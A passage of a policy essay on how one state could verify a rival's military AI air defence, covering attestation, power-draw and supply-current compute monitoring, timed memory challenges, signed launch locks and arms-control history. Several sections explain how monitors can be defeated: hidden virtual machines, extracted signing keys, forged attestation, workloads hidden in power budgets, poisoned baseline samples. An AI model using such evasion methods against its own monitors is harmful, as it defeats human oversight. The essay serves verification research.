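As with A's sensor logs, the hash can't show that the record was true when it was made, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Harack and colleagues also question whether centrally stored data would be what the weapon used. B would learn about a violation months after the attack, by which time A might have replaced the software several times. Even late discovery could deter a government that expects an inquiry.

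### Limits that B can see from outside

Evidence about software soon goes out of date because software can change quickly. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that are visible and slow to change, such as a weapon's size, weight, power, endurance and payload. States worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they contain AI, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles instead of warheads.

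A could promise to station only interceptors with a range of 30 kilometres near the border. If B's air corridors were 50 kilometres away, no change to the software would let those interceptors reach an airliner there. B could estimate the range by watching test flights and measuring the missile's size. An estimate from last year would probably still be right, since a longer-range interceptor needs a different motor and new tests. But A would give up longer-range defence near the border, and B would learn nothing about how the interceptors choose their targets.

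Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules on visible behaviour, such as how close an autonomous ship may come to other vessels. B could watch for violations without seeing any code. Past compliance is weaker evidence than a short range, though, because an update can quickly change how a system behaves.

### Weapons that erase themselves

Armed forces expect the enemy to capture some of their weapons, so they build in anti-tamper protection that may erase the keys and the software if someone opens the case. B's inspectors want to examine the weapon in much the same way as an enemy laboratory would, so their inspection could trigger the same erasure.

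If A switches the protection off before an inspection, B can't be sure what else A changed while the case was open. If A leaves it on, it may erase the memory when the inspectors open the case. The best compromise is probably to put the parts that B needs to see in a separate compartment without this protection. In an interceptor, those parts would be the rule for breaking off an attack and the small detector that recognises an airliner. The steering software and the details of the seeker could stay in the protected part.

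A case that erases the interceptor's key when opened might also help B. If B's inspectors had watched A close the case, an interceptor that could still sign reports would probably be intact. Harack and colleagues consider a battery-protected key, derived from the chip's physical variations, that would vanish if the device lost power or was damaged. However, a flat battery would look like cheating. A wrecked interceptor couldn't sign anything either, so B could learn what it had been running only if its fingerprint survived in a separate record.

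### Updates that reach the field in hours

When A sends out a software update to counter a new decoy, all of B's hashes for the affected software go out of date. Some interceptors will get the update within hours and others, in storage or on the move, will get it a week later, so several versions will be in use at once.

A device that warned B about every change would make matters worse. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a harmless update just before a conflict could set off the alarm and convince other states that the weapon's owner was breaking the agreement. Locking each weapon to a single model would prevent such alarms, but Harack and colleagues regard the loss of updates as a major technical and political problem.

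As with the gate, A could keep the rule that breaks off attacks fixed, here in read-only memory, and update the rest freely. Before sending out each new version, A would give B a cryptographic commitment to it. Every hash stored in the weapons' measurements should then match a version A had committed to, and any other hash would show that A had loaded something undeclared. B could pick old versions at random to be examined in an audit room once they no longer mattered militarily.

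This preserves a history that A can't easily rewrite, and it lets A respond to a decoy the same day. But it doesn't stop A from declaring a version that attacks airliners, using it that night and opening it for inspection six months later.

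## How could a state show that no other system commands its forces?

If every hash from A's interceptors matches a version that A declared, B knows what those interceptors ran, but not whether A has other interceptors or another computer that can launch the declared ones. Attestation shows only that the disclosed program runs on some machine. Sole control means that every order to fire comes through that program, so one exception anywhere in the country would disprove it.

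B would have to exclude at least four exceptions:

- **A second virtual machine on the same server.** It runs a different program beside the attested one.
- **An undeclared server.** It sits in a basement and reaches the launchers through a cable that B has never seen.
- **A manual chain of command.** A general telephones a battery, and a soldier turns a key on the launcher.
- **Forces that never used the network.** A's fighter jets and warships can also shoot down an airliner.

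Gloria Z describes the first of these as a gaping hole in plans that rely on TEEs. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with another model, and the isolation that protects the first machine also prevents it from detecting the second. The gate can avoid this problem by running on its own small computer without a hypervisor. It is harder to rule out a second system on the servers that run A's large model, because they have far more capacity than any one program needs.

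No check on software can deal with the fighters and warships. A's pledge has to list the forces it covers, and B has to judge what the forces not listed could do.

### Accounting for computing power

Most research on undeclared AI relies on compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. Baker and colleagues say the verifier has to check both that known data centres do no undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centres. A rational cheater would exploit whichever check is weaker.

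A would start by declaring every AI chip and its location. B could then put power meters outside the machines, where A's software can't alter the readings. Every operation uses energy, so B should be able to use the readings to set an upper bound on how much hidden work the machines could have done.

The limit is loose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an NVIDIA A100 uses per operation. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied, with zeros using little energy. B can't see the numbers, so it has to accept energy use at the higher rate. A can do its declared work at the lower rate and use the remaining energy for hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

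Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds about 0.13 picojoules per operation of total capacity. The most that A could hide, as a share of that capacity, is

[0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13] / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining 58% of the chip's time. It does, because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, and 0.58 × 2 is also 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic.

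That is a worst case, and A may not be able to reach all the favourable extremes at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. They lower the theoretical limit to 5.9%, but only if B can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume the hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads they measured. The chip must also be warm from use. No method for independently reading the clock speed is ready for use, and nobody has extended the calculation from single chips to a whole data centre.

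The pattern of a GPU's supply current reveals more about its work than the total does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the GPU did declared work. A program then flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared tasks, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

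The verifier has to be sure that the recordings of declared work are genuine, which is the same initialisation problem as in warhead inspections. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 samples of training to them made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training, without raising extra alarms that could have warned the verifier.

The experiment used one small model on one chip, and the hidden work was training. B would worry more about a slightly retrained copy of A's declared model. That copy would perform the same operations in the same order, so it might draw almost the same current.

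*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains that network taps make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, though they don't directly prevent the work itself. This is useful if the result is a new model, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but less useful if it is a launch order, which fits into a few bytes.

### Timed memory challenges

B could also try to leave no spare computing capacity for a hidden program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no trusted hardware in the machine.

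1. B loads a large block of random data, which A can't compress, into the GPU's memory.
2. At a moment that A can't predict, B sends a new random number.
3. The GPU computes a hash that mixes this number with data from all over the block.
4. B checks the answer and how long it took.

If A has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for another model, A has to retrieve it over a slower connection. Reading 60 gigabytes takes roughly 0.02 seconds from a modern GPU's own memory, but about a second over the GPU's connection to the rest of the server. B could use the declared model's weights instead of random data, to check that they are still in memory.

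Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Their method can distinguish one GPU model from another, but an identical GPU could answer in place of the one being tested. That would be a serious gap for B, since A could keep the identical GPU in the next room. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that a related test, which shows that a device has erased its memory, can work even if the device has outside help. The connection to the helper must be relatively slow, so B would have to control the cables.

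The test also can't cover some memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains that a wiping program can't overwrite the operating system and drivers it depends on. Engineers can shrink this unwiped memory but can't eliminate it. A detector with 4,000 two-byte weights takes up only eight kilobytes, so it could easily fit there.

### Why one small server is enough

Compute accounting works best against projects that need a lot of computing. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that capacity stayed hidden, a secret training run could take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty. The table compares this training run with two programs that could replace parts of A's air defence. It uses a rule of thumb of about two operations per model weight for each token or sensor reading.

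| Hidden work | Operations per second | Share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days** | 10¹⁷ | 1% |
| **Model with ten billion weights, reading 1,000 tokens a second** | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.0002% |
| **Detector with 4,000 weights, 1,000 readings a second** | 8 × 10⁶ | Less than a trillionth |

Limiting hidden work to 0.01% of the data centre's capacity would be a remarkable achievement. The secret training run would then take about 30 years, but there would still be room for 50 copies of the model in the second row.

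State A wouldn't need the data centre, because a single GPU could run that model and a cheap laptop could run the detector. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

Accounting can't show that no other computer gives orders, but it could still help B by making it harder for A to train a large new model in secret.

### Locking the weapon instead of the computer

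A's rival program is harmless to B if no interceptor accepts its commands. B could therefore ask A to fit every interceptor with a lock that blocks those commands, rather than search for hidden computers.

1. With B's inspectors watching, each gate computer creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the computer, and its security chip lets only the disclosed build use it.
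2. Technicians from both states store the public key in the interceptor's lock, in memory that software can't change.
3. When the gate's conditions are met, the gate signs an order that names the interceptor and carries a running number, so that nobody can reuse it.
4. The lock checks the signature. If it is valid, the lock connects the circuit that ignites the motor.

An undeclared server could still calculate whatever A liked, but neither it nor a general on the telephone could sign an order. B now has to check that all 500 interceptors have working locks and that the key is still secret, rather than whether there is another computer anywhere in A. That is still hard, but B knows what to inspect.

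The first weakness is the signing key, which A's laboratory might extract from the gate computer, as researchers have extracted keys from commercial processors, and then use to sign orders on any machine. Replacing the keys regularly would limit the damage, but whoever can change the public key in a lock controls the weapon, so A and B could require both states to sign any such change. This would give B no say over individual launches, but it would let B delay the replacement of a gate computer lost in battle. A would therefore want each lock to hold the public keys of several spares from the start.

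A could also disable the lock. Suppose it is a circuit board between the launcher and the motor, a technician can wire around it in ten minutes, and B needs six hours to put its missiles back on alert. Fifty teams could unlock all 500 interceptors in 100 minutes, long before B was ready. If the lock were deep inside the interceptor and took two hours to replace, the same teams would need 20 hours, and they would have unlocked 150 interceptors by the time B was ready.

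Those hours help B only if it notices when the work starts. A could instead replace the locks quietly during routine maintenance over several years. The random call-ins would almost certainly expose A if it replaced 150 locks, but if it replaced only five, the first call-in would probably miss them, and five might be enough for a surprise attack.

### Permissive action links

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting locks of this kind, called permissive action links, to its nuclear weapons in Europe. It worried that an ally, a thief or one of its own officers might use a weapon without the president's approval. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, and later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers put the lock deep inside the weapon, so bypassing it means taking much of the weapon apart.

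This shows that armed forces will accept a lock on a weapon they may need at short notice, and that a lock can delay someone who has the weapon in hand. But the American locks protect the owner from everyone else. The government that wants the weapon locked also builds the lock, chooses the code and can change it whenever it likes. A's lock would have to protect B from A itself, which has the drawings, the workshops and as much time as it needs.

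An owner can also defeat its own lock without altering it, by setting an obvious code. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that for years the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The US Air Force has denied this. A foreign inspector looking at the lock from outside couldn't have told who was right.

A lock that B could trust would therefore need joint design, random selection and seals, as the warhead detectors did. But it would be much simpler than the detectors, because it would only have to check a signature and close a switch.

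### How arms control looked for undeclared weapons

Locks on 500 interceptors prove little if A has another 50 hidden in a forest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews arms control's long record with this problem. The first American–Soviet treaties relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count missiles. Later ones, including START and New START, added several layers of verification.

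- **Baseline declarations.** Each side listed the number, types and locations of its weapons.
- **Data exchanges.** Under New START, the two sides updated these lists twice a year and reported changes in between.
- **Unique identifiers.** Every missile and heavy bomber covered by New START had its own number.
- **Inspections.** New START allowed up to 18 a year. START also let inspectors visit certain plants to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles there.
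- **Satellites.** Both sides promised not to interfere with them.

The declarations didn't have to be trustworthy, because the other side could try to disprove them. A photograph of a missile in a forest can show a violation only if there is a list of declared missiles to check it against. If A hid five batteries and B had a 20% chance of spotting each one in a given year, B would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that year.

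A would object that B could use a list of locations to target A's batteries. Instead, A could send B 100 hashes every day, one for each battery, each computed from the battery's location, its interceptors' numbers and a random number. If B's satellite photographed a battery, A would have to reveal the data behind one of the hashes to show that it matched that place and day. The other 99 locations would stay secret. A couldn't cheat by submitting a hash for every possible hiding place, because it could send only 100.

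According to Baker, the strongest verification system of each type, including those of START and New START, has had no known major failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards were weaker and did fail. They concentrated on nuclear sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Many states later accepted an additional agreement that makes it politically easier to inspect suspicious sites.

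A verification scheme based only on attestation would repeat this mistake, since it would check only declared computers, however thoroughly. The power to demand an inspection anywhere helps, but governments hesitate to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The nuclear methods also depend on the physical features of what inspectors are looking for. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and long-range missiles are large. A computer that can run a launch program has none of these features. Interceptors and their launchers are harder to find than long-range missiles because they are smaller and made to move, but they are easier to find than a computer because they are visible from above and need factories, crews and test firings. B should therefore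 count launchers and check their locks, and leave compute accounting to agreements about large AI projects.

Such arrangements also need both governments to keep cooperating. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### When a commander can overrule the program

Suppose A has solved these problems and every interceptor obeys only the gate. A's generals will still ask what happens if the gate is wrong. If they can overrule it, the disclosed procedure is incomplete, because the decision also depends on their judgment. If they can't, a machine makes a decision about war, and A might be breaking its pledges to keep humans in control, such as the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

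An officer could overrule the program by stopping a launch it recommends or by ordering one it forbids. Only the second conflicts with A's promise to B, which is a promise of restraint. The gate already allows only the first, since a launch needs both sensors as well as the officer's approval. Petrov's decision in 1983 was also a refusal to act on a computer's report.

The power to order a forbidden launch is the difficult part. A's commanders would insist on an emergency code in case B jams the infrared satellite, and a secret one would destroy the value of the lock. The better solution is to put the exception into the disclosed gate:

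`launch = officer_approves and ((radar_confirms and infrared_confirms) or emergency_order)`

The emergency order could require the signatures of two named commanders, and using it could stop the regular messages confirming to B that the two-sensor rule is in force. The gate would remain the only route to the interceptors. B would know that A's commanders can set the rule aside and that it would probably learn when they did, but B could not predict from any inspection whether they would.

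Human approval can also become a formality. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the commander of US nuclear forces in March 2026 called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission. Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. In A's case, the gate's records would show how long each officer took to approve a launch and how often officers refused. If officers approved every recommendation within two seconds, their approval would add little to the input from the two sensors.

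Human control has the opposite effect on threats. Suppose A discloses a program that retaliates automatically if B attacks, so that B can't hope for A's leaders to lose their nerve. If an officer can stop the launch, B can hope that the officer will. A therefore can't prove to B that the threat is fully automatic while keeping a human in control of it.

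## How much certainty should a rival demand?

Even with a lock on every interceptor, B can't rule out an undeclared system that commands some of A's forces. It will also have doubts about the chips, the sensor data and the seals. If B rejects every arrangement that leaves some doubt, it will never accept one. Woolf (2011) notes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Governments that wanted treaties anyway had to decide how much doubt to accept. In Washington, that debate produced two standards, "adequate" and "effective" verification.

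### Adequate and effective

The older standard dates from the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to Woolf, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. They didn't reduce this standard to a single number. The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists five levels of confidence, from high to very low, and cites 1979 testimony by Harold Brown, then secretary of defense.

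Satellites and other remote sensors did most of the monitoring. Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, testified that he preferred them to inspectors because on-site inspections could create ambiguities (Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*).

The Reagan administration said that "adequate" verification was not enough and called for "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* presented the new standard as stricter, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. Woolf explains that Reagan's officials wanted to detect smaller violations too, because they thought that Moscow would break rules even when it gained no military advantage and that letting it do so was politically damaging. For example, a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, clearly violated the 1972 treaty but would have been of little use in shooting down American missiles.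 A government could overlook it under the adequate standard but not under the effective one.

The two standards were nearly the same for violations that could change the military balance. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defended the INF Treaty in the Senate in 1988 by claiming "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some indication of it. Under Nitze's best-known definition, cited in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, verification is effective if the United States will detect any militarily significant breach of the limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This is the adequate standard in slightly different words. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* contains much the same test and describes it as what the president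 meant by "effective".

The test remained in use after the Cold War. Gottemoeller (2010), the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that the larger question was whether the United States would discover significant Russian cheating well before it became a threat.

### Three inspections or seven

Neither standard specifies how many inspections are enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover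 underground tests.

Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspecting three at random would give a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 31% chance. (Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and done better.) The calculation shows how much four more inspections would help, but not whether 14% is too low or 31% is high enough. Three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept and, as Daley points out, neither number came from a seismologist. Each extra inspection also gave the other side another opportunity to spy.

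Technical evidence mattered in the debate over a nuclear test ban, but both sides could use it. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes the argument over cavity decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how easily a state could use it in secret depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions that made cheating easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

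A politician in B who wanted a military AI treaty to fail could raise a different threat at every hearing, since sabotaged transistors, stolen signing keys and undetectable backdoors are all real. No engineer could answer all of them. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that states have to negotiate it for each agreement.

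### A violation that matters, found in time

B can still apply the American test to A's air defence. To do so, B has to define a militarily significant violation, work out how much warning it would get and decide what it could do with that warning.

Nuclear inspectors have set numbers for how much missing material they need to detect and how quickly. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For plutonium, a significant quantity is eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. If the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect its diversion within about a month.

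Suppose B keeps its missiles off alert because of A's two-sensor rule, and needs six hours to put them back. One battery that ignored the rule could shoot down an airliner, which would be a disaster but would not leave B defenceless. B's generals calculate that A would need to free about 200 of its 500 interceptors from the rule to clear the sky of B's patrols at the start of a war. That is B's militarily significant violation, and B would detect it in time if

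time to notice + time to respond < time A needs to prepare

The table applies this to three cases. The missile figures are only illustrative. The lock figures assume, as before, that A has 50 teams of technicians and that each lock takes two hours to replace.

| What A does in secret | Time A needs | Time B needs to respond | Time left for B to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builds a new missile force** | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
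| **Loads another program, with no locks on the interceptors** | 10 minutes | 6 hours | None |
| **Replaces locks deep inside 200 interceptors** | 8 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |

In the second case, B would be almost six hours late even if it noticed the new program immediately, so better sensors can't fix the problem. Uppsala University (2026) argues that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections to investigate anomalies. That is the right priority for software, and the gate's signed message every minute is a form of continuous monitoring, but such monitoring only shortens the time B needs to notice a change. Daley similarly argues that discovering a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

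B therefore has to change one of the other two times. It can insist on locks or waiting periods that slow A down, or keep enough missiles on alert that it doesn't need six hours. The result also depends on how many interceptors B considers enough to matter. If B's generals set that number at 50, A would need only two hours to replace the locks, and the same equipment would fail the test.

A last-minute swap would be risky for A too. The new program would have to work the first time, at many batteries at once, though A had never openly used it there. Woolf notes that hiding a violation can reduce a state's confidence in the weapons involved. This probably deters software swaps less than missile violations, because A can rehearse with the software in a simulator.

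### Cheaters who fear being caught

Late detection can still deter A if A has something to lose. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Most earlier protocols assumed either that a participant would follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, which was often too optimistic, or that it would do anything to cheat, which made the protocols slow.

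Aumann and Lindell assumed a "covert" adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that honest participants will catch cheating with at least a specified probability, called the deterrence factor. For example, one participant prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the other picks nine at random to open and check. They then use the tenth. A single bad copy goes undetected about one time in ten, so the deterrence factor is about 90%. Accepting this instead of near certainty makes the protocol much faster.

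Whether a given probability is enough depends on what is at stake. If d is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating, then cheating doesn't pay when

d × C > G

Suppose A would gain 10 points by secretly dropping the two-sensor rule in peacetime, because its batteries would react faster. If caught, it would lose 50 points, because B would put its missiles back on alert and other states would cancel agreements with A. To deter A, B needs a more than 20% chance of catching it. Monthly checks that each have a 5% chance of success would be enough, since together they would have a 46% chance of catching A within a year.

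The penalty deters A only if A expects B to impose it. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* criticized the United States for failing since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations. If A thinks B has only a one-in-four chance of acting on what it finds, the expected penalty for being caught falls from 50 to 12.5, and B needs a detection chance of more than 80% to deter A. A published list of penalties might therefore deter A more than another layer of sensors.

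Suppose A can use the swap once, in a surprise attack that decides a war, and would gain 1,000 points. If the penalty for being caught is 50 points, the chance of detection would have to exceed 2,000% to deter A, which is impossible. A might also escape the penalty, because a defeated B couldn't impose it.

Detection could still deter A if it came early enough to make the attack fail. A would then lose the gain as well as paying the cost, so cheating would stop paying when

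d × C > (1 − d) × G

With the same numbers, d would have to be above about 95%, and only detection in time would count. If A can load a program in ten minutes, B's chance of detecting it in time is close to zero. Random audits and annual inspections can therefore keep A honest from day to day, but they can't stop a government that has decided to start a war and expects to win.

### When access is the danger

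B could ask for more access to improve its chances. In Daley's summary of an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, an inspecting state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Coe and Vaynman see this tradeoff as the reason arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if the least access the inspecting state will accept is no more than the most the inspected state can safely give.

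Suppose B wants to compare 3,000 of A's alarm records with its own flight data, but A's analysts calculate that B could find the gaps in A's radar coverage from 2,000. No number of records would satisfy both. B then develops an AI system that spots inconsistencies well enough to need only 2,000 records, but A's analysts work out that the same system could find the radar gaps from only 500. Although the monitoring has improved, A and B are now 1,500 records apart instead of 1,000.

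Daley's central argument is that a state afraid of what a rival could infer from its data will restrict access to it, which leaves more doubt about the state's compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the inspected state's original fear. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI could extract from data it hands over today.

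Daley offers reasoning and historical parallels rather than measurements, and the loop may be weaker in some cases. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and are kept apart from civilian life, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may sit in a factory full of commercial secrets. A's gate falls in between. Nobody can tell from outside which program it runs, but it runs on its own computer and holds few secrets, so A can let inspectors examine it fairly freely. The sensor records are much more like the fermenter.

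Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected and kept. An audit room that releases only a verdict is an attempt at this. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but warns that this doesn't establish filterability across a whole verification regime against a state adversary.

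Daley also wants the two sides to agree in advance on which attacks to test, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the uncertainty. Opponents would then find it harder to turn each new hypothetical attack into a crisis. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, having spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Testing AI would need much shorter cycles, since the models and chips would be obsolete long before twenty years had passed.

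### Planning for the worst

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognise that governments find this harder the more damage a technology could do. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about an adversary is also dangerous. B is no safer if it rejects imperfect checks on A's air defence, because it goes back to guessing and keeps its missiles on alert near a network that might fire by mistake.

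Demanding complete certainty can have bad results, as it did in Iraq. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that the country had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large. False claims from an informant known as "Curveball" also helped the United States make its case for invading in 2003.

The strongest reply is that weak verification can be worse than none. A government that believes it has verified something may take fewer precautions, as B would if it trusted a report that A could forge. New Paradigms Forum warns that a proposed ban on producing plutonium and uranium for weapons could become "an empty shell of a treaty" that only seems to meet a security need. Some of the worst scenarios are also quite plausible in A's case, because researchers have already forged attestation reports with cheap equipment and A has the resources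 of a national laboratory.

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) suggests a way to take both arguments into account. If effective verification isn't possible, a government should say so, but it can still join the agreement if it judges that to be in its interest. B could accept imperfect checks on those terms, provided its generals didn't plan as though the checks were perfect.

How much evidence B needs also depends on what it believed beforehand. In 2002, the United States and Russia signed a treaty on nuclear reductions with no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. Suppose a cheating A has a 50% chance of producing a convincing false report. If B starts with even odds that A is honest, a convincing report raises its confidence to 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that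 A is cheating. If B starts at 95%, the same report raises its confidence to 97%. The governments that most need verification start with the most suspicion, so they need stronger evidence to reach the same confidence.

### What B could do with partial proof

B doesn't have to choose between trusting A completely and ignoring the evidence. It can ask how much confidence each possible step requires. The threshold from the cooperation game can also be written as

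confidence needed = loss if the claim is false / (loss if false + gain if true)

The losses and gains in this table are illustrative, apart from those in the third row, which come from the earlier example.

| What B does in reliance on A's claim | Gain if true | Loss if false | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waits ten minutes to investigate before answering a shootdown** | 2 | 1 | 33% |
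| **Takes a few missiles off alert** | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| **Takes all its missiles off alert** | 2 | 101 | 98% |
| **Dismantles its missiles** | 10 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

The overall confidence of about 74% in the earlier example would justify the first two steps but not the others. Sole control is the hardest link to check, so the real figure may well be lower, which would make even the second step doubtful.

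The first step is still useful because many dangerous failures would be accidents, and partial checks are much better at finding accidents than deception. If a technician missed an update and a battery still ran last month's program, nobody would be trying to hide the error. The battery's measurement would not match the expected one, and A would want to know as much as B would. Records that A can't rewrite could also help B distinguish a faulty sensor from an order to attack, perhaps quickly enough to prevent retaliation.

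Such modest steps also fit the current politics better than a disarmament treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, and that a return to the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three major nuclear powers. It sees more potential on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons, because concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control.

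Taking missiles off alert is a larger risk, but B can put them back on alert in six hours. It could start with a few missiles, watch how A behaves and stop if the evidence gets worse. Dismantling missiles in reliance on A's software would be reckless at any level of confidence the available tools can provide, because B would need years to rebuild them and A could change the program in ten minutes.
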